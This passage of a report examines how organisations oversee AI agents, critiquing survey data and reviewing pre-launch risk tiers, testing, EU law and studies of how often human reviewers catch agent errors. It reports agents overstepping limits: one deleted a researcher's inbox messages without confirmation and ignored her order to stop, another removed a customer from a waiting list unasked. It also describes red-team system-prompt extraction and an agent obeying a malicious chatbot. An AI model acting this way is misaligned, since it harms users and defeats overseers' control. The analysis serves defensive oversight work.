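In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce over the following year. In McKinsey's survey a year later, reported by Tinkoff and colleagues, 14% said it had. Reported cuts also fell short of expected cuts in every business function the survey covered.

A change in who answered is unlikely to be the cause, because Tinkoff and colleagues found the same pattern among the 552 people who took part in both years. KPMG's published summaries contain no such check, though one would have settled much of the doubt about trusted providers.

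The share of employees in McKinsey's survey who expected job cuts at their own workplaces was more than double the share who later reported them. KPMG asks about a similar period, and the leaders it surveyed may be just as optimistic about how soon their safeguards will be ready. But it would be wrong to halve KPMG's percentages and treat the result as current practice, because job cuts are harder to carry out than an approval step, and McKinsey's respondents were predicting cuts rather than committing to them.

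### One answer or several

In August 2026 VentureBeat also asked which single investment in the reliability of AI would grow most over the next year. Plumb gives these results:

| Investment | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Human review workflows | 30% |
| Tools for observing live systems | 26% |
| Automated evaluation | 21% |
| Safety and policy evaluation | 11% |
| No increase in budget | 11% |

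Human review came first here with 30%, as output validation did in KPMG's 2026 results with 57%, but the lower share doesn't mean human review is only about half as popular as KPMG's figure suggests. When each respondent can choose only one safeguard, the shares must add up to about 100%, so a safeguard that every company uses could score close to zero if it is nobody's first choice. Growth in spending also doesn't measure current use. A retailer that already pays 50 people to check refunds might choose observation tools because it lacks them.

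Plumb notes that human review's four-point lead is also too small to be statistically meaningful. Among 140 respondents, four points is five or six people, and the margin of error on the gap is about 12 points.

The leaders KPMG surveyed could evidently choose several answers, but in the first quarter of 2025 KPMG asked them which one "best describes" their measures. Some may have taken that to mean they should choose only one.

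Splitting a safeguard into two answers can also lower its rank. In the third quarter of 2025, KPMG reported that 74% of leaders chose trusted providers, 61% a human in the loop and 42% output validation. The share who chose at least one of the last two could be anywhere from 61%, if everyone who chose output validation also chose a human in the loop, to 100%, if the two groups overlapped as little as possible. Human checking of some kind may therefore already have been more popular than trusted providers, months before KPMG's ranking showed it in first place. KPMG did not publish the overlap needed to settle this.

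### Who answers

Executives and technical staff give very different accounts of the same safeguards. Security Management's *From Data Theft to Security Control Doubts* summarises a survey of 1,878 IT and security practitioners by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, published in March 2026. Ponemon asked respondents whether their organisations had tools or processes to respond to misuse that leads to data leaks and prompt injection. Of the top executives, 65% said yes, compared with 35% of staff and technicians.

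Security Management doesn't give the size of each group, but even with 100 people in each, a 30-point gap would be more than twice the margin of error.

Executives and staff could both be answering honestly. An executive may have approved the budget for a tool that nobody has installed yet, and a technician may not know about a process that another department runs. On this question, the staff's answers are probably more reliable because they are the people most likely to carry out the response. A process they have never heard of will not help much when a refund agent starts paying the wrong customers.

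Executives know more about matters such as next year's budget or which uses the company has ruled out. Some of the difference between KPMG's and the Cloud Security Alliance's findings would therefore probably remain even if both had surveyed the same companies.

McKinsey's sample includes all ranks but leans towards senior staff. Of the respondents who answered a question about their own use of AI at work, 44% were top executives and 13% had no managerial role. On that question, Tinkoff and colleagues found that 31% of executives and senior managers reported some strain from AI, such as stress or mental fatigue, compared with 47% of middle managers and other employees. An average across the whole sample would therefore mostly reflect the views of senior staff.

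Location and company size also affect survey answers. In early 2026, KPMG asked leaders around the world how people and agents would work together over the next two to three years. At US companies with revenue of at least $1 billion, 57% expected that people would mainly manage and direct the agents. The share was 41% across North and South America, where the survey included companies with revenue down to $100 million, and 28% in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. KPMG collected all the answers in the same few weeks, so the differences must come mainly from who was answering. A ranking of safeguards from large US companies may be equally untypical of companies elsewhere.

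### Who pays

Nearly every organisation that pays for these surveys sells something that would help with the problem the survey found.

| Survey | Who paid | What the payer sells | Gap the survey found |
|---|---|---|---|
| KPMG, global | KPMG | AI consulting and pre-built agents | 81% of "AI leaders" say they can manage AI risk at scale, against 63% of others |
| McKinsey (Tinkoff and colleagues) | McKinsey | Consulting | 80% say AI has made them more productive, but only 37% see any effect on company profit |
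| Cloud Security Alliance | Token Security | Software for managing agents' identities and access | Only 21% have a formal process for retiring agents |
| Ponemon (Security Management) | OpenText | Information management and security software | 43% cite a lack of proper risk and security controls |
| Harvard Business Review Analytic Services (Lichtenberg) | Workato and Amazon Web Services | Automation software and cloud computing | Only 12% have risk and governance controls fully in place |
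| VentureBeat (Plumb) | VentureBeat | Technology news and research | 61% of those who test before launch had a system pass and then fail customers |

Sponsors have a reasonable defence, because a finding that suits them can still be true. Many hire an outside organisation to run the survey, which makes it harder to distort the results. OpenText hired Ponemon, and the Cloud Security Alliance's own analysts interpreted the results that Token Security paid for. A company that sells access software also sees a lot of badly managed access, so it may know better than a neutral pollster what to ask.

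An outside pollster gives less protection against a sponsor's influence on which questions are asked. In the survey that Workato sponsored, respondents answered questions about "enterprise orchestration", which means connecting a company's systems and data in one governed layer and is close to what Workato sells. Lichtenberg reports that 8% had it in place to prepare for agents and 74% were working on it or planning to. The percentages may be accurate, but orchestration appears among the leading preparations for agents partly because the survey included it. A sponsor with a different product might have asked about a different safeguard, such as sandboxing.

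Sponsors also influence rankings through the wording of the answers. KPMG has alliances with Google Cloud, Microsoft, Salesforce and other large suppliers, and the phrase "trusted tech providers" flatters such companies. Fewer leaders might have chosen a plainer answer, such as "we rely on our supplier's safeguards". However, KPMG published the fall to 44% when it could have left that answer out of its summary, as it did with others. The result is somewhat more believable because it does not serve KPMG's interests.

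Most of these surveys found that safeguards lag behind the use of agents, but most of their sponsors would benefit from that conclusion, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The same finding from a sponsor with nothing to sell would add more evidence than another survey from a security company.

### Checks for a reader

These checks take a few minutes and apply to any ranking of safeguards:

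- Find the number of respondents and divide 100 by its square root. This gives a rough margin of error in percentage points, about 9 for 130 people and 5 for 400. Treat answers closer together than that as tied.
- Read the question itself, if it is available, and look for the verb. If current use and plans share one percentage, look for the split.
- Add up the percentages. A total near 100% suggests one choice each, and a total near 300% may mean that everyone picked three.
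- Check whether the percentage covers all respondents or only those whose organisations use agents.
- When a safeguard rises or falls sharply, see whether unrelated answers in the same edition moved too. If they did, suspect the sample.
- Look up the respondents' jobs, countries and company sizes. For a question about what is running today, give more weight to the people who run it.
- Find out what the sponsor sells, then look for the same result from someone who doesn't sell it.

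## What do organisations settle before an agent goes live?

Some of the easiest protection comes from decisions an organisation makes before launch. If the online retailer never gives its agent fraud disputes, nobody has to catch the agent's mistakes in handling them. The retailer has to decide what the agent may do, whose product to use, whether it works well enough and who will be responsible for it, roughly in that order.

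### Which tasks to allow

IMDA advises deployers to weigh how likely a failure is and how much harm it would do. Failures become more likely when an agent has more freedom, a more complicated task or more contact with outside material. The harm depends on how bad one mistake would be, whether anyone can undo it, and how many people, records and systems the agent can affect.

Sometimes the right answer is not to use an agent. A fixed rule is enough to refund the shipping fee on late parcels.

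IMDA's framework includes a worked example from Dayos, a Singapore company that sells software for automating office work. Dayos put an agent in charge of its own IT help desk. Before launch it scored every type of request on three points: how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The scores produced three tiers:

| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
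|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests, status enquiries | Act without an engineer, with biweekly audits of a sample |
| 30% | Failed connections between systems, corrections to accounting categories | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Security changes, software releases, changes to permissions | Nothing |

The scheme is sensible, but the lowest tier is riskier than it looks. Dayos classes password resets as fully reversible. The reset itself is, but if the agent resets a password for an impostor, the impostor can copy confidential files before anyone notices, and nobody can undo that. The tiers also overlap, because "access requests" are in the lowest and "changes to permissions" are in the highest, and granting someone access usually means changing their permissions.

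The overlap matters because the Dayos agent reads each request and either resolves it or passes it to a person. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies advise that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when an action needs approval. Dayos could follow that advice by giving the agent an account that cannot change sensitive permissions, regardless of how it interprets the request.

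Refunds are harder to sort, because IMDA counts payments as irreversible. By Dayos's standard, even a $9 refund would not qualify for full automation. The retailer might reasonably accept that risk because losing $9 is cheap, but it also has to consider the total. With 2,000 refunds a day, a limit of $200 per refund still allows losses of up to $400,000 a day, or $800,000 over an unattended weekend. The retailer therefore needs a daily limit too. Its full list might look like this:

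| Action | Severity of one mistake | Can the retailer undo it? | Reach | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell a customer where a parcel is | Low | Usually | One customer | Agent acts alone |
| Refund up to $200 | Low | Not reliably | Thousands of payments a day | Agent acts alone, within a daily total |
| Refund more than $200 | Moderate | Not reliably | A few payments a day | Employee approves |
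| Decide a fraud dispute | High | Only partly | One customer, perhaps their bank | Agent may not decide |
| Change the refund limits | High | Yes, but not refunds already sent | Every later refund | Agent has no access |

The list covers actions rather than whole tasks because an agent chooses its own steps, and a harmless task can include a harmful step. In a case the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published in August, an agent completed a user's request partly by removing another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved the removal, and the agent could not reverse it.

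The drug company MSD, another of IMDA's examples, instead ranks agents on five levels by how freely they can act. The lowest levels get a quick review, the middle ones an impact assessment, and the higher ones a review by the company's systems architects. MSD is also building software that checks agents' actions against policy as they run, and will not enable the higher levels of autonomy until that software is in place.

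The Brazilian bank Bradesco uses a classification tree to sort AI uses by whether they involve personal data, whether they run live or in batches, and whether a person must stay in the loop. Each combination leads to a risk level and a set of safeguards. This example comes from *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (Markovic, 2026), an article on interviews that Amazon Web Services conducted with 154 executives at 128 organisations.

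The same interviews show the value of a quick approval route for low-risk uses. Some organisations still used review procedures designed for six-month IT projects, and when a two-week experiment had to wait a month for approval, some teams stopped asking. Strict review can therefore leave a company with more unreviewed agents. Amazon sells AI services and would benefit from faster approvals, but the problem is familiar from earlier kinds of unauthorised software.

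### What agents may not decide

The consulting firm PwC advises companies to bar agents from deciding whom to hire, promote, discipline or dismiss. These decisions can seriously harm a person even when the company could technically reverse them. Bank of Singapore sets a similar limit in its checks on wealthy customers. Its agents read tax filings and company reports and draft a memo on where the customer's money came from, but cannot accept or reject the customer.

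Such a ban still leaves the agent with some influence. PwC's *AI agents as workforce counterparts* (2026) points out that an agent which selects the facts and structures the recommendation already shapes the decision. If the retailer's agent summarised a fraud dispute and left out the customer's delivery photo, the employee deciding the case might never know the photo existed. The ban works better if the employee can open the original file.

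Many companies seem to avoid these problems by giving agents easy work. Business Standard's *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (2026) cites a survey of 500 enterprises by the IT company Infosys and the research firm HfS. Almost 60% said their most advanced agents performed simple, rules-based tasks, and only 12% were comfortable giving agents broad access to sensitive data.

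### What a trusted supplier takes on

Using a "trusted provider" was the most common answer in KPMG's 2025 surveys. A good supplier does take over some of the work, but the retailer keeps a share of every item:

| Matter | What the supplier can take on | What stays with the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Testing the model and the standard product | Testing the agent with its own refund policy and payment system |
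| Security | Fixing flaws in the product | Protecting the agent's token and choosing safe settings |
| Liability | Paying the losses that the contract covers | Answering to customers and bearing the other losses |
| Permissions and data | Providing the means to restrict access | Deciding which records the agent may open |
| Supervision | Providing logs and alerts | Having someone read them and act |

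The liability row depends entirely on the contract. IMDA advises deployers to check its terms on security, performance guarantees and data protection, and to reconsider the deployment if there are gaps. If the supplier's liability were capped at a year's fees of $60,000, it would cover less than a sixth of the losses on the worst possible day under the $200 limit. Even full compensation would arrive after the harm, so a contract does little for customers in the meantime.

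A supplier also cannot test every combination of products its customers use. MSD found that suppliers generally test agents within their own systems, while the risk rises when an agent starts acting in someone else's. By default, MSD confines each supplier's agent to that supplier's products. The retailer could likewise let a customer-service agent draft refunds in the customer-service software but not send them through a separate payment system. This restriction would remove most of the agent's usefulness.

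Before signing a contract, a deployer can ask the supplier for evidence that the product supports the deployer's safeguards. IMDA suggests looking for a separate identity for each agent, access keys with narrow permissions, and logs of the tools the agent used. If a product lacks these, the deployer can choose another supplier, build its own agent or keep sensitive data away from the product. The deployer can check whether these features exist, so asking about them is more informative than asking whether the supplier is trustworthy.

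Any outside tools an agent uses also pose a risk, because attackers sometimes publish malicious ones under names that resemble legitimate products. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend keeping a list of approved tools and versions and regularly checking that they are still secure.

### Testing before launch

IMDA recommends testing whether an agent completes the task, follows company policy, uses the right tools in the right order, and handles errors and unusual cases. For the refund agent, a tester might submit a complaint about a cracked kettle, then check whether the agent refunded the right amount, opened only the relevant order, and read the current refund policy before paying.

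A few successful runs are weak evidence that an agent is reliable, because it can respond differently to the same request. If a fault affects a share p of cases, the chance that n independent tests all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a fault in one refund out of 1,000, there is about a 90% chance that 100 tests would all miss it. The retailer would need about 3,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At 2,000 refunds a day, the live agent would make the mistake about twice a day.

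Even 3,000 tests help only if they resemble real complaints, and attackers will deliberately write unusual ones, so testers have to try to break the safeguards. The consultancy Knovel Engineering did this for City Developments Limited, a Singapore property company whose internal agent answers questions about the business. To find out whether employees could get information they had no right to see, Knovel's testers logged in with restricted accounts and approached forbidden subjects gradually, for instance by using a property account to ask about a hotel's revenue. They compared the answers with those that authorised accounts received. They also gave the agent partly correct versions of its hidden instructions to see if it would fill in the rest.

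Google and three Singapore government agencies tested agents that operate a computer through its screen, as a person would. One agent, which helped people apply for social assistance, included unnecessary personal details in a significant number of cases. Its recorded reasoning showed that it sometimes assumed it had to use everything it had been told. In another test, the agent sometimes opened arbitrary web addresses because a malicious chatbot told it to. An organisation can fix problems like these before launch with fairly little effort, by tightening the agent's instructions or restricting it to a list of approved websites.

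The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also warn that testing can mislead, because agents may behave differently during an evaluation. They recommend rolling agents out gradually and granting more access and autonomy only as results justify it. Singapore's Government Technology Agency did this with coding agents from established suppliers. It tested them first, then limited them to its own staff and lower-risk systems, with no connections to outside tools. During that phase, it built central logging and an approved route for connecting tools before it began extending access to other agencies.

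The retailer could start with 50 refunds a day and have an employee check each one. At that rate, reaching 3,000 cases would take 60 days, so a short pilot is more likely to reveal common faults than rare ones.

### Who is responsible

Several teams usually work on an agent, so a company has to name who does what. For an agent that drafts internal reports, PwC's Singapore firm has a use case owner who is responsible for making sure the use is appropriate and properly supervised. A risk team advises on safeguards, a technical team builds and monitors the system, and employees check drafts before using them. At the retailer, the refund agent's owner might be the head of customer service, who can change or stop the refund process.

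Most large organisations have at least put some department in charge of AI in general. The AI Index and McKinsey surveyed about 500 organisations between December 2025 and January 2026, through people responsible for or expert in AI governance, risk or investment. Stanford HAI gives the function with primary responsibility for AI governance:

| Function | 2024 survey | 2025 survey |
|---|---|---|
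| Information security | 21% | 21% |
| Risk and compliance | 13% | 19% |
| AI-specific governance roles | 14% | 17% |
| Data and analytics | 17% | 13% |
| Internal audit or ethics | 4% | 5% |
| No function | 9% | 5% |

McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) uses the same survey to score how developed each organisation's responsible-AI practices are, from 1 (the basics exist) to 4 (a comprehensive programme is running). Organisations with clear ownership averaged 2.6, compared with 1.8 for those without it.

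That comparison probably overstates the benefit of having an owner. The 2.6 must be the average for only the highest-scoring kinds of owner, which McKinsey identifies as AI-specific roles and audit or ethics teams. Only 5% of organisations had no responsible function, so if all the others had averaged 2.6, the overall average would have been close to 2.6, but McKinsey reports 2.3. The same figures imply that organisations that gave the job to another department averaged roughly 2.2, only about 0.4 above the 1.8 for those with no owner. That 1.8 also comes from only about 25 organisations.

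This is only a correlation. A company that takes AI risk seriously is likely to appoint an owner and do many other things well, and McKinsey found higher scores among companies that spent at least $25 million on responsible AI. Governance is also one of the five areas the score covers, so appointing an owner may raise the score directly. The case for a named owner rests more on common sense, because somebody needs the authority to switch the refund agent off.

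### Inventories and changes

An owner can look after an agent only if the company knows it exists, and most of the security staff in the Cloud Security Alliance's survey had recently discovered an agent they had not known about. IMDA recommends a central catalogue that links each agent to a responsible person or department and lists its permissions. The retailer's entry would list the head of customer service, the order database, the payment system and the model version.

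If the catalogue is a spreadsheet, it will miss any agent that its creator forgets to add. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest that company systems refuse access to any agent not in the catalogue. They also recommend regularly comparing the catalogue with the agents actually running. Refusing access to unlisted agents gives employees a practical reason to register them, but it cannot catch an agent that works through an employee's own account.

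Organisations also have to approve an agent again when it changes, because a new model, an added tool or an edited prompt can make the earlier tests irrelevant. In the payment tests described above, two models from the same developer behaved in opposite ways when a seller asked for a second payment, so even a switch to a cheaper model from the same developer warrants new tests.

IMDA suggests a light review for small changes, such as prompt refinements, and a full review for model updates or greater autonomy. That is reasonable for most edits, but a one-line prompt change, such as telling a refund agent to close complaints quickly, can do a lot of damage. It seems safer to base the level of review on what a change could make the agent do.

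Suppliers make some changes that the deployer may not notice. PwC recommends contract terms on model updates, and reviews on fixed dates and after a change of system, role or model. The retailer could also rerun the same few hundred test complaints every week and investigate if the results change.

### What the law requires

Article 14 is one of the two articles in the EU's AI Act that deal most directly with human control. It mainly applies to providers, the Act's term for organisations that develop an AI system or market it under their own name. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can understand the systems' limits, override their output and stop them.

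Article 26 requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Deployers must monitor the systems and, if they have reason to think one presents a risk, suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. They must also keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months.

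Neither article applies yet. Both were due to take effect in August 2026, but an EU amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). The new date is 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment, employee evaluation and access to education, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For high-risk AI built into products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*.

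An ordinary refund agent is not on the Annex III list, so these duties would not cover it even in 2028. They would cover a similar agent if the retailer used it to shortlist job applicants. The Act already imposes a smaller obligation, which is to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot. The compliance company Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act Digital Omnibus* notes that this rule kept its date of 2 August 2026. The duty falls on the provider, which would be the retailer if it had built the agent.

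The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, already applies to agents that handle personal data. It also restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on people. Refusing a $90 refund would probably not have such an effect, but refusing a loan could.

### What governments advise

Singapore launched its framework for agents in January 2026 and updated it in May. It is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* (2026) notes that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. IMDA also asks deployers to give users a human contact in case the agent fails, and advises them to maintain employees' basic skills. If nobody at the retailer remembers how to process a refund by hand, switching off the agent stops all refunds, so managers may hesitate to do it.

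American guidance is also advisory. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, released the joint guidance with the Australian Signals Directorate, the US National Security Agency and others on 1 May. The agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad access. Taken literally, this would probably rule out the refund agent, because it handles personal data and money. IMDA would allow such an agent with suitable limits and approvals, which is closer to what companies are doing. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a voluntary framework for managing the risks of all kinds of AI.

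The survey by the AI Index and McKinsey also asked which rules influenced organisations' decisions on responsible AI. Stanford HAI reports these shares:

| Rule | Legal status | Share influenced |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Binding | 60% |
| EU AI Act | Binding, with the main high-risk duties postponed | 43% |
| ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI | Voluntary | 36% |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary | 33% |
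| US presidential executive order on AI | Directed at federal agencies | 21% |
| OECD AI Principles | Not binding | 16% |
| None of these | – | 12% |

Voluntary standards come surprisingly close to the AI Act in reported influence, perhaps because they give companies a ready-made procedure to adopt or show to customers. However, "influence" could mean anything from redesigning an approval process to reading a summary. The answers also date from before the EU postponed its August 2026 deadline, so the AI Act may now be less of a priority for some companies.

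## How well does human oversight of agents work?

Before launch, the online retailer decided that an employee must approve every refund above $200. The rule prevents a bad payment only if that employee notices the problem. In recent studies, people noticed about 12% to 60% of the errors and unwanted actions they could have caught. They did especially badly when approving a long run of routine requests.

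### Four ways to involve a person

Suppose a customer has two recent orders, a $40 kettle and a $90 toaster, and writes that the kettle arrived cracked. The agent opens the wrong order and decides to refund $90. What happens next depends on where the retailer has placed a person:

| Form of oversight | What the employee sees | What the employee can do |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | The proposed $90 refund, before any money moves | Refuse it, at the cost of a short delay |
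| Output validation | The complaint, the refund and the reply, but not the orders the agent looked through | Correct the refund if the check comes before payment, or else ask the customer for $50 back |
| Human on the loop | One line among hundreds on a live screen | Stop the agent, though this refund has probably gone |
| Escalation by exception | Nothing, because $90 is below the $200 limit | Nothing, unless someone discovers the mistake later |

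The software that carries out the agent's payments holds each proposed refund until someone approves it. Reid and colleagues call this an approval checkpoint.

The strictest form of oversight doesn't always give the overseer the most information. An employee who sees only "refund $90" has no reason to object, but one who validates the whole case can see that the customer complained about a kettle and the agent replied about a toaster. Someone monitoring many cases at once can also spot patterns that individual approvers might miss. If the agent started refunding toasters to every customer, forty similar lines on a live screen would look odd, but four employees who each approved ten might not notice.

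The timing of checks matters more for longer tasks. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) describes eight people working with agents that operate a computer. When something went wrong, they typically read the agent's history from the beginning to find the mistake, then had to correct it and have the later steps redone. Checking only at the end therefore took a lot of work, but watching constantly left no reason to use an agent. Six of the eight said they were still unsure when to check, even though they could take control at any moment. For the refund agent, the natural time to check is just before payment, because until then the agent only reads information.

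### What a reviewer needs

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as people deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening when necessary, and assesses it by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. By that standard, an approval button counts as effective oversight only if there is evidence that it stops bad actions.

Under this framework, an overseer needs enough understanding to recognise a problem and enough control to act on it. The framework also covers the overseer's skill and motivation, and the time the organisation allows. The retailer's reviewer therefore needs to know what the agent did, be able to change the outcome, and have both the time and a reason to look.

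Approval prompts often fail because the person approving doesn't know what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems involving agents and users' files. In 31 of them, the problem arose partly because prompts showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a user who approves a routine-looking request to run a setup script authorises everything in the script.

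Human oversight requires the ability to stop an agent as well as to see what it is doing. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her real inbox without confirmation and did not stop when she told it to. She could see what was going wrong, but the approval step was only an instruction that the agent could ignore.

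Oversight also depends on reviewers' incentives, which are easy to overlook. If the retailer rewards its staff for closing cases quickly, they have a reason to approve refunds without questioning them, especially since they may never be held responsible for a wrong approval.

Gaube and colleagues also distinguish real-time oversight, which deals with individual outputs, from systemic oversight, in which someone reviews results over days or weeks and changes the system. One employee might correct the toaster refund, while the head of customer service notices that the agent keeps confusing customers' orders and has the fault fixed. The framework combines expert views, so it helps show how oversight can fail but not how often it does.

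### How much one person can review

Even at 30 seconds each, checking all 2,000 refunds a day would take about 17 hours, more than two employees' full working days.

Reviewing only the largest 5% means 100 refunds, which takes 50 minutes. But suppose 1% of refunds are wrong, so the agent makes 20 errors a day. If large refunds are no more likely to be wrong than small ones, only about one of those 20 errors will be among the 100 that the employee reviews. The employee may miss that one too:

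errors caught = errors made × share of refunds reviewed × share of reviewed errors noticed

A reviewer who notices half the errors would catch 20 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.5 a day, or one every two days.

Checking the largest refunds still makes sense if the aim is to save money. Suppose the largest 100 refunds average $150, the other 1,900 average $20, and each error wastes the whole refund. The one error among the large refunds costs about $150, and the 19 among the small ones cost about $380. Checking the large refunds takes 50 minutes and covers 28% of the money at risk, while covering the rest would take almost 16 hours.

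The retailer can work out which refunds are worth checking. A review pays for itself when:

chance of an error × chance that the reviewer notices it × loss if nobody does > cost of the review

A 30-second review by someone paid $30 an hour costs 25 cents. If an agent has a 1% chance of issuing a refund in error and the reviewer notices half of these errors, the review saves more than it costs only when the refund is larger than $50. The same reasoning applies to losses other than money, such as a leaked address, though they are harder to put a figure on.

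This method leaves small refunds unchecked, so it could miss a misread policy that affects only cheap items. Checking a small random sample of all refunds helps. If a fault affects 10% of refunds, a random sample of 20 has an 88% chance of including at least one faulty refund and takes ten minutes to check. A sample this small is unlikely to catch rare errors, and it doesn't stop bad payments outside the sample.

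### How often people catch errors

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the largest recent experiment, though the company has an interest in the result. In the experiment, 1,053 paid testers used its coding agent, Claude Code, in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An automated check, in which another AI model reviews each action, blocked 89% of the same commands.

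Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue or habit may explain the drop, but people who click quickly also get through more prompts, so careless testers may have made up a larger share of the later group.

The testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, and none of their own work was at risk, so they may well have been less careful than developers protecting a real project. Anthropic also published the result to explain why it was replacing manual approval with the automated check. But even if ordinary users stopped dangerous commands at three times the testers' rate of 13.6%, most of those commands would still get through.

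In an experiment reported in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people with at least basic programming skills each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the supplied tests did not reveal. The researchers had warned participants that the tests covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden faults (39%).

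In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did some checking beyond the compulsory test, so most of the failures were not due to laziness. But participants checked a specific requirement of the task in only 40 cases, and their checking produced evidence that could reveal the fault in only 35. In five of those 35, the participant looked at the evidence but did not recognise what it meant.

In one task, the agent's code was meant to add up a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Participants fixed this fault in 75% of attempts but fixed another task's fault in only 8%, so the 39% average depends heavily on which faults the researchers chose.

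Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had caught a fault. When they missed one and gave a confidence rating, 79% of the ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5 that the code met every requirement. Programming skill did seem to help, as the seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of faults and the six beginners fixed 17%, though these groups are small. Experience of using agents made no detectable difference. A retailer choosing reviewers should probably value knowledge of refunds over knowledge of AI.

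Reviewers do somewhat better when judging a finished answer. In the last of three small studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a large technology company to judge answers from a web-searching agent. Participants had about five minutes for each answer and could look things up themselves. Judging by the published figures, they caught 26 of 48 wrong answers (54%), even though they knew their only task was to look for errors.

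People without a technical background can also catch some unwanted actions. Yan had 113 of them supervise a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action, another relied on automated review, and a third wrote standing rules. Judging from the published figures, people who approved each action blocked roughly 60% of the actions that overreached, slightly more than the automated review did. This is the opposite of Anthropic's result, perhaps because 18 prompts are too few to become tedious, or because the automated reviews differed.

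Human detection rates are lower still in real work. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) reports on three experiments in which a person worked with a team of AI agents. The person detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors made by the specialised agents under the team's lead agent. The agents found many problems by reading code and logs, while the person was more useful for noticing results that made no physical sense. The low human share is therefore less worrying than it would be for an employee working alone.

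| Study | What people checked | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* | Specialised agents' errors in three real experiments | 12%, 12% and 26% |
| Anthropic | One dangerous command among routine prompts | 14% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Hidden faults in short programs | 39% |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | Wrong answers from a web agent | 54% |
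| Yan | Actions beyond the user's request, approved one at a time | About 60% |

None of these studies involved refunds, and their tasks differ too much for an average to be meaningful. But an employee who clicks through 100 refunds in 50 minutes is probably most like Anthropic's testers. If that employee noticed 14% of errors, reviewing all 2,000 refunds would take 17 hours and stop about three of the day's 20 errors. The smallest refund worth checking would rise from $50 to about $180.

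Supervision can still help when reviewers err on the side of stopping. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people who supervised agents on websites with manipulative designs avoided more of the manipulation, often by ending the task when the agent did something unexpected. They also became less aware of the manipulation because they were switching attention between the agent's written plan and the screen. At the retailer, stopping whenever in doubt would prevent some bad refunds but delay many good ones.

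### What users do in practice

Outside experiments, people approve almost all the permission prompts they see. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of them. By August, Anthropic put the figure at 97%.

A high approval rate does not prove that people are careless, because if 97% of requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 97% of all requests. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, which suggests that they pay more attention when there are fewer decisions and each is about something they care about. However, users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39% doesn't show that they are good at spotting danger.

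Many users avoid permission prompts altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. Automatic approval was a contributing factor in 80 of the 290 reports of damaged or endangered files. Users who skip the prompts may have sensibly decided that the risk was small, or may just have been tired of answering hundreds of them in a session.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how habits change with experience. New users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5% to about 9%. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent before it stops.)

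In Anthropic's interpretation, experienced users move from approving every step (human in the loop) to watching and intervening (human on the loop). That is plausible, but users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by cases where the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Much of this intervention guides the agent's work rather than preventing harm, and a developer who interrupts often may still miss a command that deletes a database.

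Anthropic also examined almost a million individual actions by agents that other organisations had built on its models. About 73% appeared to have a person in the loop in some way. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex ones, where mistakes were probably hardest to spot. Claude made these classifications from limited context, and "in some way" could cover anything from approving a payment to reading a summary afterwards.

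*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) combines interviews with a survey of software practitioners. In the survey, 30.8% of respondents said they reviewed an agent's changes step by step. One interviewee complained that following an agent's reasoning too closely turned the user into "more of a maintainer of AI".

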